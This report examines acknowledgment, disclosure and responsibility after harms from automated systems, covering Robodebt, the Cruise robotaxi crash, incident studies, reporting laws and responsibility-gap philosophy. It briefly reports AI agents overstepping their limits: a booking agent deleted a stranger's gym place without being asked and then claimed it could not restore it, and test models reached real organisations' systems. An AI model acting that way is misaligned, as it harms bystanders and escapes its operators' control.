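# Acknowledgment and redress for people harmed by autonomous system errors

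## What redress is and how often harmed people receive it

Redress means acknowledging the harm done to a person, repairing what can still be repaired, compensating them for the rest and taking steps to prevent a repeat. Courts, governments, companies and armies all have customary ways of doing this when a person makes the mistake. Those customs fit less well when a machine makes it, because often nobody intended the harm and sometimes nobody noticed it. Three cases illustrate the range.

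*Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a public inquiry, estimated that an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt raised false welfare debts against about 433,000 people. The debts totaled roughly A$1.73 billion.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

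In a case that became public in August 2026, an Australian named Andrew asked an AI agent (a program that acts on its own to carry out a task) whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent deleted a stranger's place on the list. When Andrew told it to put the stranger back, it replied that this was impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

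### What counts as an autonomous system error

In this report, an autonomous system error is a wrong output or action by a machine that affects someone before any person has properly checked it. The fault can lie in the code, in the rule the code follows, or in how people set up the system. In 2026, for example, misconfigured test environments let models built by the AI company Anthropic into the real systems of three organisations, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

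The definition excludes deliberate misuse, such as a stalker generating fake images of a victim, and also advice that a person really weighs before acting. It covers the gym case because Andrew wanted to move up the list but, as Sharma (2026) reported in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, had never asked the agent to remove anybody.

Robodebt's core was arithmetic that anyone could do on paper. The scheme averaged a person's income over time, which amounted to assuming steady earnings all year, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explained. For example, a student might live on benefits for 13 fortnights, then find work and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The year's income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. On that average, the student seems to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and so to owe money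 back.

This is an autonomous system error because officials treated the calculated number as the decision. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) describes averaging "without other evidence, to determine entitlement". If a clerk had compared the figure with the student's payslips before any letter went out, the same arithmetic would have been a harmless first guess.

### Five forms of reparation

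The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), a resolution adopted in December 2005, lists five forms of redress that victims can expect. Each has a counterpart in the case of the student's false debt.

| Form | What the UN list puts under it | What it would mean for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Returning the victim to the earlier position: liberty, home, job, property | The agency cancels the debt, refunds any repayments and corrects its records |
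| Compensation | Money for damage that one can put a price on, including mental harm, lost earnings, moral damage and legal costs | Payment for distress, for interest on a loan the student took out to pay the debt, for an accountant's fee |
| Rehabilitation | Medical and psychological care, legal and social services | Counselling, and sessions with a debt adviser |
| Satisfaction | Ending the violation, publishing the truth, restoring the victim's reputation, public apology, sanctions, commemoration | The agency calls off the debt collectors, explains how the false figure arose, declares that the student owed nothing and apologises |
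| Guarantees of non-repetition | Changes to institutions, training and laws | A rule that no debt notice goes out without evidence of earnings in each fortnight |

Restitution and compensation are easy to confuse because both can be paid by bank transfer. A refund is restitution, since it returns the money the agency took from the student. It doesn't cover the interest on the loan or the months of worry, which call for compensation.

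Satisfaction, the least familiar of the five terms, is the broadest category and includes acknowledgment, disclosure and apology. The General Assembly calls for an apology "including acknowledgement of the facts and acceptance of responsibility", so a letter that only expresses regret for any inconvenience would meet neither requirement.

The General Assembly wrote this list for much worse things than most machine errors. The preamble limits it to gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the law of war, and says it creates no new legal duties. That scope could include an unlawful air strike, but not a lost place in a gym class. The five forms are therefore used here only as vocabulary, without implying that the law requires all of them whenever software goes wrong. The principle that reparation should be proportional to the gravity of the violation and the harm does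 apply well to machine errors. The stranger at the gym needs the place back and an explanation, but not counselling.

Redress overlaps with appeal, which is a request to change a decision, but goes further. If the student wins an appeal, the debt disappears, which is part of restitution. But the payment for distress, the apology and the new rule may never come, and everyone else with the same kind of false debt still appears to owe it. Often there is no decision to appeal, as with the woman whom the taxi dragged.

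Punishment differs from redress because it is directed at the wrongdoer. Harmed people can get nothing even when a regulator fines the company heavily, or be paid in full without any of the company's staff facing consequences. The two overlap somewhat, since the General Assembly counts sanctions against those liable as one kind of satisfaction. But it also holds that a person is a victim whether or not anyone identifies, prosecutes or convicts the perpetrator. This principle is helpful for machine errors because there may be no culprit to convict.

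The law can also make someone pay without punishing anybody. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a harmed person who claims it must prove it. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, even if the harmed person doesn't prove negligence.

### How often redress happens

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried to count what follows when AI harms people. They started with 1,060 incidents, all the complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Three researchers read the summaries, and the team picked out 671 incidents in which something tangible had followed, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. From a random 200 of these, they identified ten types of action and grouped them under four goals. They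 then checked 20 more incidents and found no new types.

Reading everything by hand a second time was impractical, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 Turbo read the summary and linked articles for each incident and mark which actions had occurred and who had taken them. On a test sample of 200 incidents, 20 for each type of action, the model matched the human coders on 87% of the actions and 79% of the actors, compared with 93% and 90% agreement among the human coders themselves.

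| Goal | Share of incidents | Actions that count towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Public statement by the responsible party (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigation (34%), start of legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, bans, criminal charges or dismissals (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal of content or recall of a product (11%), design change (11%), change of law or policy (7%), discontinuation (4%) |

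The shares overlap because one incident can involve several actions. The share in the third row is still much lower than those in the first two, and the gap is even larger on a closer look at the categories.

In this study, "acknowledgment" includes any public statement by the responsible party, even a denial, as well as protests by outsiders. That is much broader than an admission that the harm happened and that one's own system caused it. For example, the study counts Tesla's response to a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, in which the company released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Air Canada came closer to an admission when it accepted that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised to update the system. Xiao and colleagues give no separate figure for statements like Air Canada's, but the share must be below 54%, possibly far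 below.

The 15% figure for remedy has a similar problem because it includes penalties as well as compensation. Sweden's privacy authority, for example, fined the national police for using facial recognition software without proper authorisation, but such fines generally go to public bodies rather than the people affected. Compensation, including refunds and settlements, appeared in 65 incidents, or 6.13%, though the paper's discussion section gives 7%. Public statements by the responsible party were more than eight times as common. The sums paid in compensation varied widely. DoorDash, the delivery company, paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices, while a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational harm caused by autocomplete suggestions.

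The 6% figure is uncertain because the model classified compensation correctly in only 16 of 20 test incidents, worse than for most other actions, and the published accuracy table doesn't separate false alarms from misses. Rough arithmetic suggests the true rate is likely between about 4% and 10%. The upper figure assumes that all four errors were misses among ten real cases of compensation, so the model found only 60% of them and the true total is nearer 108 incidents. The lower figure assumes that all four were false alarms among ten cases the model had flagged, which puts the true total nearer 39. These bounds are loose because the test sample was so small, but compensation appears rare in either case.

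Harmed people appear mostly as complainants and litigants. Users of a system started legal action in 84 incidents, and people harmed by a system they had never used did so in 27. Xiao and colleagues write that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often than those directly affected, but their own counts (23 and 44 incidents) suggest the opposite. Their broader point still holds, because they recorded no design change, recall or policy change initiated by harmed people.

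The repository is a larger source of uncertainty. It draws mainly on news reports, which miss some redress. A company may refund a customer quietly or settle on confidential terms, and a lawsuit may end years after reporters have lost interest. The repository also includes deliberate misuse as well as error, and many entries in which nobody had an obvious claim to money, such as the criticism of a start-up that sold mood tracking for workplaces. The 6% figure may therefore understate how often people with a real loss get paid.

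Other gaps have the opposite effect and make redress look more common than it is. Journalists pick up dramatic cases, and Xiao and colleagues note that companies' statements typically come in response to media scrutiny, legal threats or public backlash. Someone who loses a benefit or is turned down for a job and never learns that software was the cause gets no redress, and the case never enters the repository. The study also counts incidents rather than people, so a scheme that falsely bills hundreds of thousands of people counts the same as one wrong answer from a chatbot. One settlement is enough to mark an incident as compensated, even if most victims receive none of the money. The true rate for small everyday harms is probably well under 6%, because few of them get the publicity that prompts a response.

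### When several companies built the system

Part of the explanation for these low figures may be that the company able to fix a fault, the company that knows about it and the company facing the harmed person are often three different companies. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, studied redress in AI supply chains, the networks of firms that supply one another with models, data and tools. They sort responses to harm into four types:

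- Recourse halts the harm, through an action by either the responsible party or the harmed one.
- Repair corrects it, with the aim of returning the harmed party to the earlier state.
- Reparation compensates for it.
- Prevention heads it off before it occurs, which includes learning from the last time.

The four types mostly match the UN list. Repair corresponds to restitution and prevention to guarantees of non-repetition, while the General Assembly counts halting the harm as part of satisfaction. The General Assembly uses "reparation" for all five forms, but Hopkins and colleagues use it only for compensation. Making halting the harm a separate type is an improvement, because it is the most urgent step when the software is still running. The four do not include rehabilitation as a separate type.

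Acknowledgment is missing too, and here the two lists disagree on substance. Hopkins and colleagues treat recognition of a harm as a precondition for any redress, and say it need not come from the responsible party. Their view seems right if recognition means knowing that a harm occurred, since a journalist or a regulator can establish that. But it seems wrong for the statement "our system did this to you", which only the responsible body can make and which the General Assembly treats as due to victims in its own right. The rest of the discussion therefore treats acknowledgment as part of redress.

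In their account, each of the four types depends on two conditions. The necessary parties must agree to the remedy or face enough pressure to accept it (consensus), and the remedy must be physically, technically and legally possible (achievability). At the gym, Andrew was willing to restore the stranger's place as soon as he understood what had happened, but his agent had no way to do it.

Hopkins and colleagues use a hypothetical hospital to show how both conditions can fail at once. One company supplies software that transcribes doctors' dictation into patient records. A second supplies a model that reads those records and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first company ships an update that improves transcription overall but garbles a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis model then underestimates some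 patients' risk, and doctors respond to them too slowly.

The hospital can stop the harm by switching off the sepsis model. Repair is harder because the transcription company is at fault, and it may not know that it affected anyone and has little commercial reason to find out. The sepsis company may not know that the transcription company exists. Patients can sue for compensation, but only if somebody traces the error back through the records.

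Market structure affects which step fails. If one firm owns the whole chain, it can find and fix the fault fairly easily, but it has little incentive to admit the fault and can blame how the hospital used the product. If many small firms compete, the hospital can switch suppliers, but this doesn't help if the replacement sepsis model reads the same faulty transcripts.

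## Disclosure: telling people that a system has harmed them

Disclosure means giving the facts of an error to the harmed person, a regulator or the public. People who don't know that a system harmed them won't ask for an apology or a refund, so redress can't begin. The patients in the hospital example may never learn that a software update contributed to their harm.

Harmed people, regulators and the public need different information. The harmed person needs to know what happened to them, that a machine played a part in it, and whom to ask for a remedy. A regulator needs technical detail and numbers to decide whether the system should keep running. The public needs enough information to judge the risk, and some readers need enough to recognise that they may be among those affected.

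Telling one audience about a harm rarely informs the others. Regulators often keep incident reports confidential, a press statement may never reach the people it concerns, and a private letter to one victim doesn't inform the rest.

### Why the victim is often the last to know

When a human clerk or driver makes a mistake, it is usually possible to identify who was responsible. Someone who lost a place on a gym waiting list because of an autonomous system's error would see, at most, that the place was gone, which looks the same as a booking glitch or having forgotten to press a button.

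Many automated harms are also omissions. A job applicant whom a system ranks 400th gets no interview, and probably no letter explaining why. Even a person who does get a letter can learn of the harm without learning its cause. The student with the false welfare debt sees a figure but can't tell from it alone that it came from averaging a year's income. The student might well assume the mistake was their own and pay.

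The companies that built or ran the system usually hold the records that would show whether it caused the harm (the inputs, the software version, what staff saw on their screens). Some errors also can't be detected from a single case. A patient whose sepsis risk was scored too low can't tell, even from their complete medical file, whether the model was faulty or they were unlucky. Detecting the fault requires comparing thousands of patients.

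### The Cruise crash

The case of the woman whom a Cruise taxi dragged in San Francisco is useful here, even though she knew she was hurt, because it left an unusually detailed record of what a company knew, when it knew it and whom it told. Most of that record comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. But its clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and it interviewed none of the regulators.

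At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit the woman as she crossed against the light. The impact threw her in front of the taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked hard but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and failed to detect that she was underneath. The taxi was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision, and it dragged her at roughly 7 miles an hour as it did so.

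Cruise kept leaving out the dragging, which was the fact most relevant to a claim against it. The police thought the Nissan's driver "most at fault" for the collision, but the taxi alone caused the dragging.

At first Cruise's staff didn't know that the car had dragged the woman. An engineering director worked it out from the car's data and posted it at 3:45 a.m. in the company's emergency chat channel, which had 77 employees in it at the time. By about 7 a.m. managers had discussed it at two meetings. But press officers had drafted a statement overnight saying that the car came to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, and they kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that leaders thought they would lose credibility by editing a statement they had already agreed on. The public first learned of the dragging on 6 October from Forbes,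 which had heard about it from a local politician.

Cruise planned to play regulators the full 45-second video and answer whatever they asked. Before the meeting with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes. Nobody from Cruise raised it in the meeting, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the crash report Cruise filed an hour later and the ten-day update both omitted the dragging, although the report form asked for "post-crash details".

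The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, maintains that the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably tried to play the whole video, though a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The video did play properly for city transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the car moving again, asked to see the footage several more times, and got honest answers.

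On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars because, it said, the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information (Mathews, 2024). Cruise then took its whole US fleet off the road, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

Three financial penalties followed, all for poor disclosure and none for the injury itself:

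- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, collected $112,500. Cruise had offered $75,000, but a CPUC ruling asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had kept the full details from the commission. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum allowed.
- Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for the two incomplete crash reports and agreed to at least two years of closer supervision.
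- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which they can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Yet in its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise accepted a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The two accounts partly concern different things, since the charge is about the written report, while the firm's case for good faith relies heavily on the attempts to play the video. Where they do conflict, the admission probably deserves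 more weight because Cruise made it against its own interest, though it was part of a negotiated deal and doesn't establish which employee intended what. According to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024), the utilities commission turned down a request from the city's transport agency that it conduct its own investigation, and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for.

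The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, none of which went to the woman. Fortune (2024), citing an unnamed source, reported that she reached a separate settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (2024) dated the deal to early 2024. By then the dragging was public and the regulators had the full video. Nobody can know what she would have received if people had still believed the account Cruise first gave the press, in which the Nissan's driver had done all the harm and the taxi had stopped.

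None of the disclosure rules that Cruise broke gave the injured woman a right to the facts. NHTSA wrote in its order that the order creates no rights for third parties. Quinn Emanuel's assignment covered what Cruise had told regulators, other officials and the media, but not what it had told the woman. When the paralegal responsible for the ten-day update asked colleagues for news of the woman's condition, the only reply was that the police hadn't responded.

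### The argument for telling the victim

The case for a duty to notify victims can be put in four steps:

1. People can't claim redress for a harm they don't know about, or claim it from the right party if they don't know the cause.
2. The operator of the system is often the only one who knows.
3. Whoever harms someone shouldn't be able to block their remedy by keeping quiet.
4. So the operator must tell them.

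The third step is the moral premise, since the first two only describe an unfortunate situation. Anyone who accepts that harmed people are owed something will find it hard to reject, because a right to redress is worth little if the other side can cancel it by saying nothing. The second step has limits, though, because in a supply chain like the hospital's, no single company may know enough to write the notice. The duty would then have to include passing information along until somebody can.

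Company lawyers will worry that a notice to the victim may become evidence in a lawsuit. It may, but any liability comes from the harm, and silence mostly saves the company money that victims could have claimed had they known. A notice can also state the facts without admitting legal responsibility for them. A more awkward problem is that a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to stop looking, so a duty to notify needs to come with a duty to keep logs and check them. Cruise was penalized for its silence, but companies whose silence was never discovered don't appear in any record. After their agents harmed outsiders in 2026, some AI companies disclosed it late or not at all, which suggests that companies are still tempted to stay silent.

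Security is a better reason to delay disclosure than to avoid it. A detailed account of how an agent got into a booking system could help the next intruder. But the stranger at the gym only needs to know that somebody's software deleted the booking and how to get it back. The technical details can wait until the gym has fixed the vulnerability. The unpublished investigation of the Minab strike illustrates the risk that a whole finding will be kept secret because some of its details are sensitive.

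Operators also object that they often don't know the cause for days or weeks, and that an early notice may be wrong. This happened at Cruise, whose first statement was false, though the people who drafted it didn't know that. The decision to leave it uncorrected caused the damage. Operators can send notices in stages, with a first one that separates what they know from what they are still checking, and later ones that correct it. At the time of the Cruise crash, NHTSA required crash reports in stages, with one after a day, another after ten days, and further updates when the company learned something material.

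The worry about needless alarm is harder to answer. If every wrong output triggered a letter, people would get many letters about harmless errors and would stop reading them. Sending letters only about serious harms would reduce the number, but it would exclude the small harms that are already least likely to get redress, and the operator, who would prefer not to write, usually decides which harms are serious enough. A simpler notice for small harms, such as a line in the customer's account saying that an automated system changed a booking by mistake, seems better than a single high threshold, though it works only where the operator can identify and reach the person.

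### What the reporting laws require

Lawmakers have so far written AI disclosure rules mainly to inform regulators. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, usually their developers, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but less time for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

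The duty isn't in force yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Latvia's central bank gives the new start dates for incident reporting as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, policing and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Latvijas Banka, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*). The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the same dates for the high-risk rules in general (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

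The same European Union amendments also change who receives some of the reports. A company that built both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it will generally report to the Commission's AI Office, which must pass the information to a national authority. Neither the earlier rules nor the amended ones require these reports to be sent to the victim. Other articles require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and allow people to ask for an explanation of some decisions that affect them badly. These rights are useful to someone who already suspects a mistake, but they don't require anyone to disclose one.

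| Law | Who must tell whom | Status | Must anyone tell the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems tell a national authority or the AI Office | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | No |
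| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models tell the state within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | No |
| UK Public Office (Accountability) Bill | Public bodies and officials tell inquiries and investigations | Introduced in September 2025; the government postponed a Commons debate on it in January 2026 | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | Organisations tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours, and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high | In force since May 2018 | Yes, above the threshold |

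The two American laws are narrower than their names suggest. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A false debt or a lost booking would fall well outside that definition. SB 53 also exempts reports of these incidents from the state's public records law.

The British bill would place a duty of candour on public servants, backed by criminal penalties, to stop them stonewalling an inquest or a public inquiry. That would help people harmed by a government system once an inquiry exists, but someone has to discover the harm first. English healthcare providers already owe a duty of candour directly to patients. When an unintended incident causes significant harm, the provider must tell the patient or their family as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of the known facts and apologise. If the faulty sepsis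 scores had hurt someone in an English hospital, and the hospital had realised it, this rule would probably have applied. It binds the hospital but not the two software companies.

Data protection law shows that direct notice can work on a large scale, and it addresses several of the objections above. The notice must be in plain language and include a contact, the likely consequences and what the organisation is doing about them. Organisations can send information to the authority in stages. They can skip the individual notice if, for example, encryption made the stolen data unreadable, and can use a public announcement if writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort.

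A European welfare agency that leaks a student's payslips has to tell the student if the risk is high, but the breach rules don't require it to explain the error if its software misreads the same payslips and calculates a debt the student doesn't owe. Extending the rules to cover such errors would take more than a change of wording, because a security team can detect a leak, while a wrong debt looks just like a correct one until somebody checks it.

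## Responsibility: who should answer when nobody intended the error

A person harmed by software can know that the software caused the harm without knowing who should answer for it. Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for certain errors, and they call this the responsibility gap. If they are right, someone could learn every fact about an error and still have nobody to hold to account.

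### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator answers for what a machine does if it works as its maker specified, and the maker answers if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. People are held responsible for what they control, and instructions give the operator control by describing what the machine will do.

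Learning machines upset this arrangement because they keep changing after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no bad command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error.

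The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. For some errors of learning systems, no person had both control and foresight.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So for those errors, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to an imaginary weapon that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they don't control what it learns later, much as parents don't control children who have left home. The officer who sent it out accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery shells that might land off target. But Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to hold the officer responsible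 the more the weapon decides for itself. Punishing the weapon would mean making it suffer, and no existing machine can suffer in a morally serious sense.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make lethal choices their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be held responsible. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and the reasons for it.

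Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) focuses more narrowly on punishment. People who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and Danaher expects that as robots cause more of the harm, there will often be no such culprit. He concedes that this shouldn't trouble a strict believer in deserved punishment, since no guilty person is escaping it. The danger is that people who still want someone punished may pick a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that can't find anyone to convict.

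*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, on the grounds that no user, developer or deployer fully controls what an agent does.

### Where the argument is weak

Fair blame plausibly requires control and foresight, but that premise doesn't specify how much a person has to foresee. People rightly blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian, even though he couldn't have known which pedestrian he would hit, because he could foresee that kind of harm.

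If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, far fewer errors fall into the gap. The lift's manufacturer couldn't have predicted that particular half hour on the 34th floor, but knew that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes keep people waiting. Matthias considers the reply that makers can predict such errors statistically, and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against an error. That seems too quick, because a company that knows roughly how often its system fails, and uses it anyway, has made a choice about that risk. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings but sets this aside as a different point, though it may be the one that matters most to someone seeking redress.

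Both Robodebt and the Cruise crash had choices like this behind them. Robodebt's averaging followed a fixed rule, so officials could have predicted its errors. Cruise's engineers may never have imagined a woman trapped under the car, but people at the company decided what the car should do after a collision and when it was ready for public roads.

Choosing to deploy a system isn't always blameworthy. Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model thoroughly, has staff check its output and saves many lives with it, but the model misses one patient in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. The hospital still made a good choice in using it. Danaher rejects the idea that anyone who builds a highly autonomous machine is automatically reckless, since people don't apply that standard to the makers of other useful devices. Nobody deserves blame for some of these errors, but careful people also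 cause accidents with ordinary tools. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, where nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

Large teams raise a separate problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze lists the dilution of agency within big design teams as one source of the responsibility gap, and Danaher expects any blame left for developers to be spread thinly over many people. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which long predates AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) contends that the responsibility gap is this same problem, unless one accepts that groups can be responsible in their own right.

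But people can still be responsible for an error when several of them contributed to it. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener imagines a self-driving car with software designed by an engineer, Carol. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, though the strength of that obligation may vary with their contribution.

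Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. This has its own practical difficulty, because a victim can't question every engineer, tester, regulator and manager who played a part, and singling out one or two would be arbitrary.

Some people think it can make sense to blame the machine, a view that The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers. Whatever its philosophical merits, punishing a machine would do little for redress, since the machine has no money and can't reopen a case or refund a debt. It could even hinder redress. Danaher cites an experiment in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer that knew this could design machines to attract blame that the manufacturer deserves.

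### Blame, payment and the duty to answer

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. A harm can create at least three separate burdens, and different parties can bear them.

| Burden | When it falls on someone | Can another party carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | They intended the harm, or were reckless or careless | No |
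| Liability to pay | A legal rule or an agreement assigns them the cost | Yes, such as an employer, an insurer or a public fund |
| Duty to answer to the victim | On Kiener's view, they helped cause a kind of harm that they were obliged to guard against | Partly, since a colleague can pass on facts but may not know the reasons for a decision |

This distinction matters more for redress than whether the gap exists. If nobody deserves blame for the missed sepsis case, an insurer can still pay the patient, and the hospital can still explain what happened. Danaher himself thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill with strict liability, rules that make one party pay for another's actions, or social insurance. But he considers the gap in deserved punishment hard to fill.

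*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the debate into "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the responsibility gap can't be resolved, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the problem. The deflationists have the better case on payment, provided somebody sets up the insurance or fund. The fatalists are right about blame in a limited set of cases. The duty to answer needs more argument, because it isn't obvious that a blameless person owes anybody an explanation.

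### The lorry driver

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. Anyone who hears of the death will regret it, but the driver will also feel what Williams called agent-regret, a painful awareness that he was the one who did it. He may want to do something for the family even if an insurer has already paid them. Williams wrote that the driver's special relation to the death "cannot merely be eliminated by the consideration that it was not his fault" (quoted in Voyiakis's article on liability for accidents).

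Wojtowicz (2023), in *Agent-Regret, Accidents, and Respect*, discusses the real case of Patricia, a motorist who hit and killed a cyclist while the sun was in her eyes. It wasn't her fault, but she spent time in a suicide unit and wrote to the state attorney asking for criminal punishment. Wojtowicz looks for ways to respond to people like Patricia that take what they did seriously without blaming them, and suggests that tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) and restorative justice may offer models. An engineer whose careful work leads to a death could be in a similar position.

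Kiener turns Williams's point about feelings into one about duties. A person who causes a kind of harm they were obliged to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. Drivers have to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the lorry driver owes the child's parents an acknowledgment of his part, an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. This answer can be very short, but he owes it even if the parents already know that he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

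Kiener argues, in part, that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The comparison isn't perfect, since the parent left something undone while the driver took every reasonable precaution. Kiener replies that the precautions still failed to keep pedestrians safe, which was their aim.

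The example of a driver who shrugs is more persuasive. If he told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would insult them and add to the harm. David Shoemaker, however, says the driver isn't answerable, because the accident reveals nothing about his judgement. That may be a good reason not to think worse of the driver, but it doesn't seem to justify his refusing to talk to the parents.

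The same reasoning applies to the hospital and its two software suppliers. Each has an obligation to guard against missed sepsis, so if their products and decisions contributed to a patient's death, each owes the family an account, whether or not anyone was careless.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Even when hundreds of people are answerable, someone has to come forward. The philosopher David Enoch argues that the lorry driver isn't responsible immediately after the accident, but can and should make himself responsible by declaring that he is. Critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener replies that with AI it doesn't need to, because many people are already answerable. When one of them volunteers, it becomes fair for the victim to turn to that person rather than to somebody else.

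Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever a military robot does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Consent partly answers Sparrow's worry that holding officers responsible would be unfair. But it doesn't make an officer guilty, and punishing someone for an act they neither chose nor foresaw looks wrong even if they agreed beforehand to accept responsibility. Danaher cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed him after the Second World War for his troops' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

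An open-ended commitment to explain a system's errors and repair the harm is much easier to defend than one to accept punishment for them. But it only helps the harmed person if whoever makes it can open the records and has money to spend.

A company is often the most suitable signatory. Companies don't have feelings, so they can't feel agent-regret, but Kiener's conditions for answering for a harm don't require any particular feeling. A company can contribute to a harm, have an obligation to guard against it, and give the reasons for its decisions, many of which will be in its minutes and test reports. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that suitably organised groups can be responsible in their own right. A company can also do things few employees could, such as recalling every affected car or keeping a promise after the people who made it have left.

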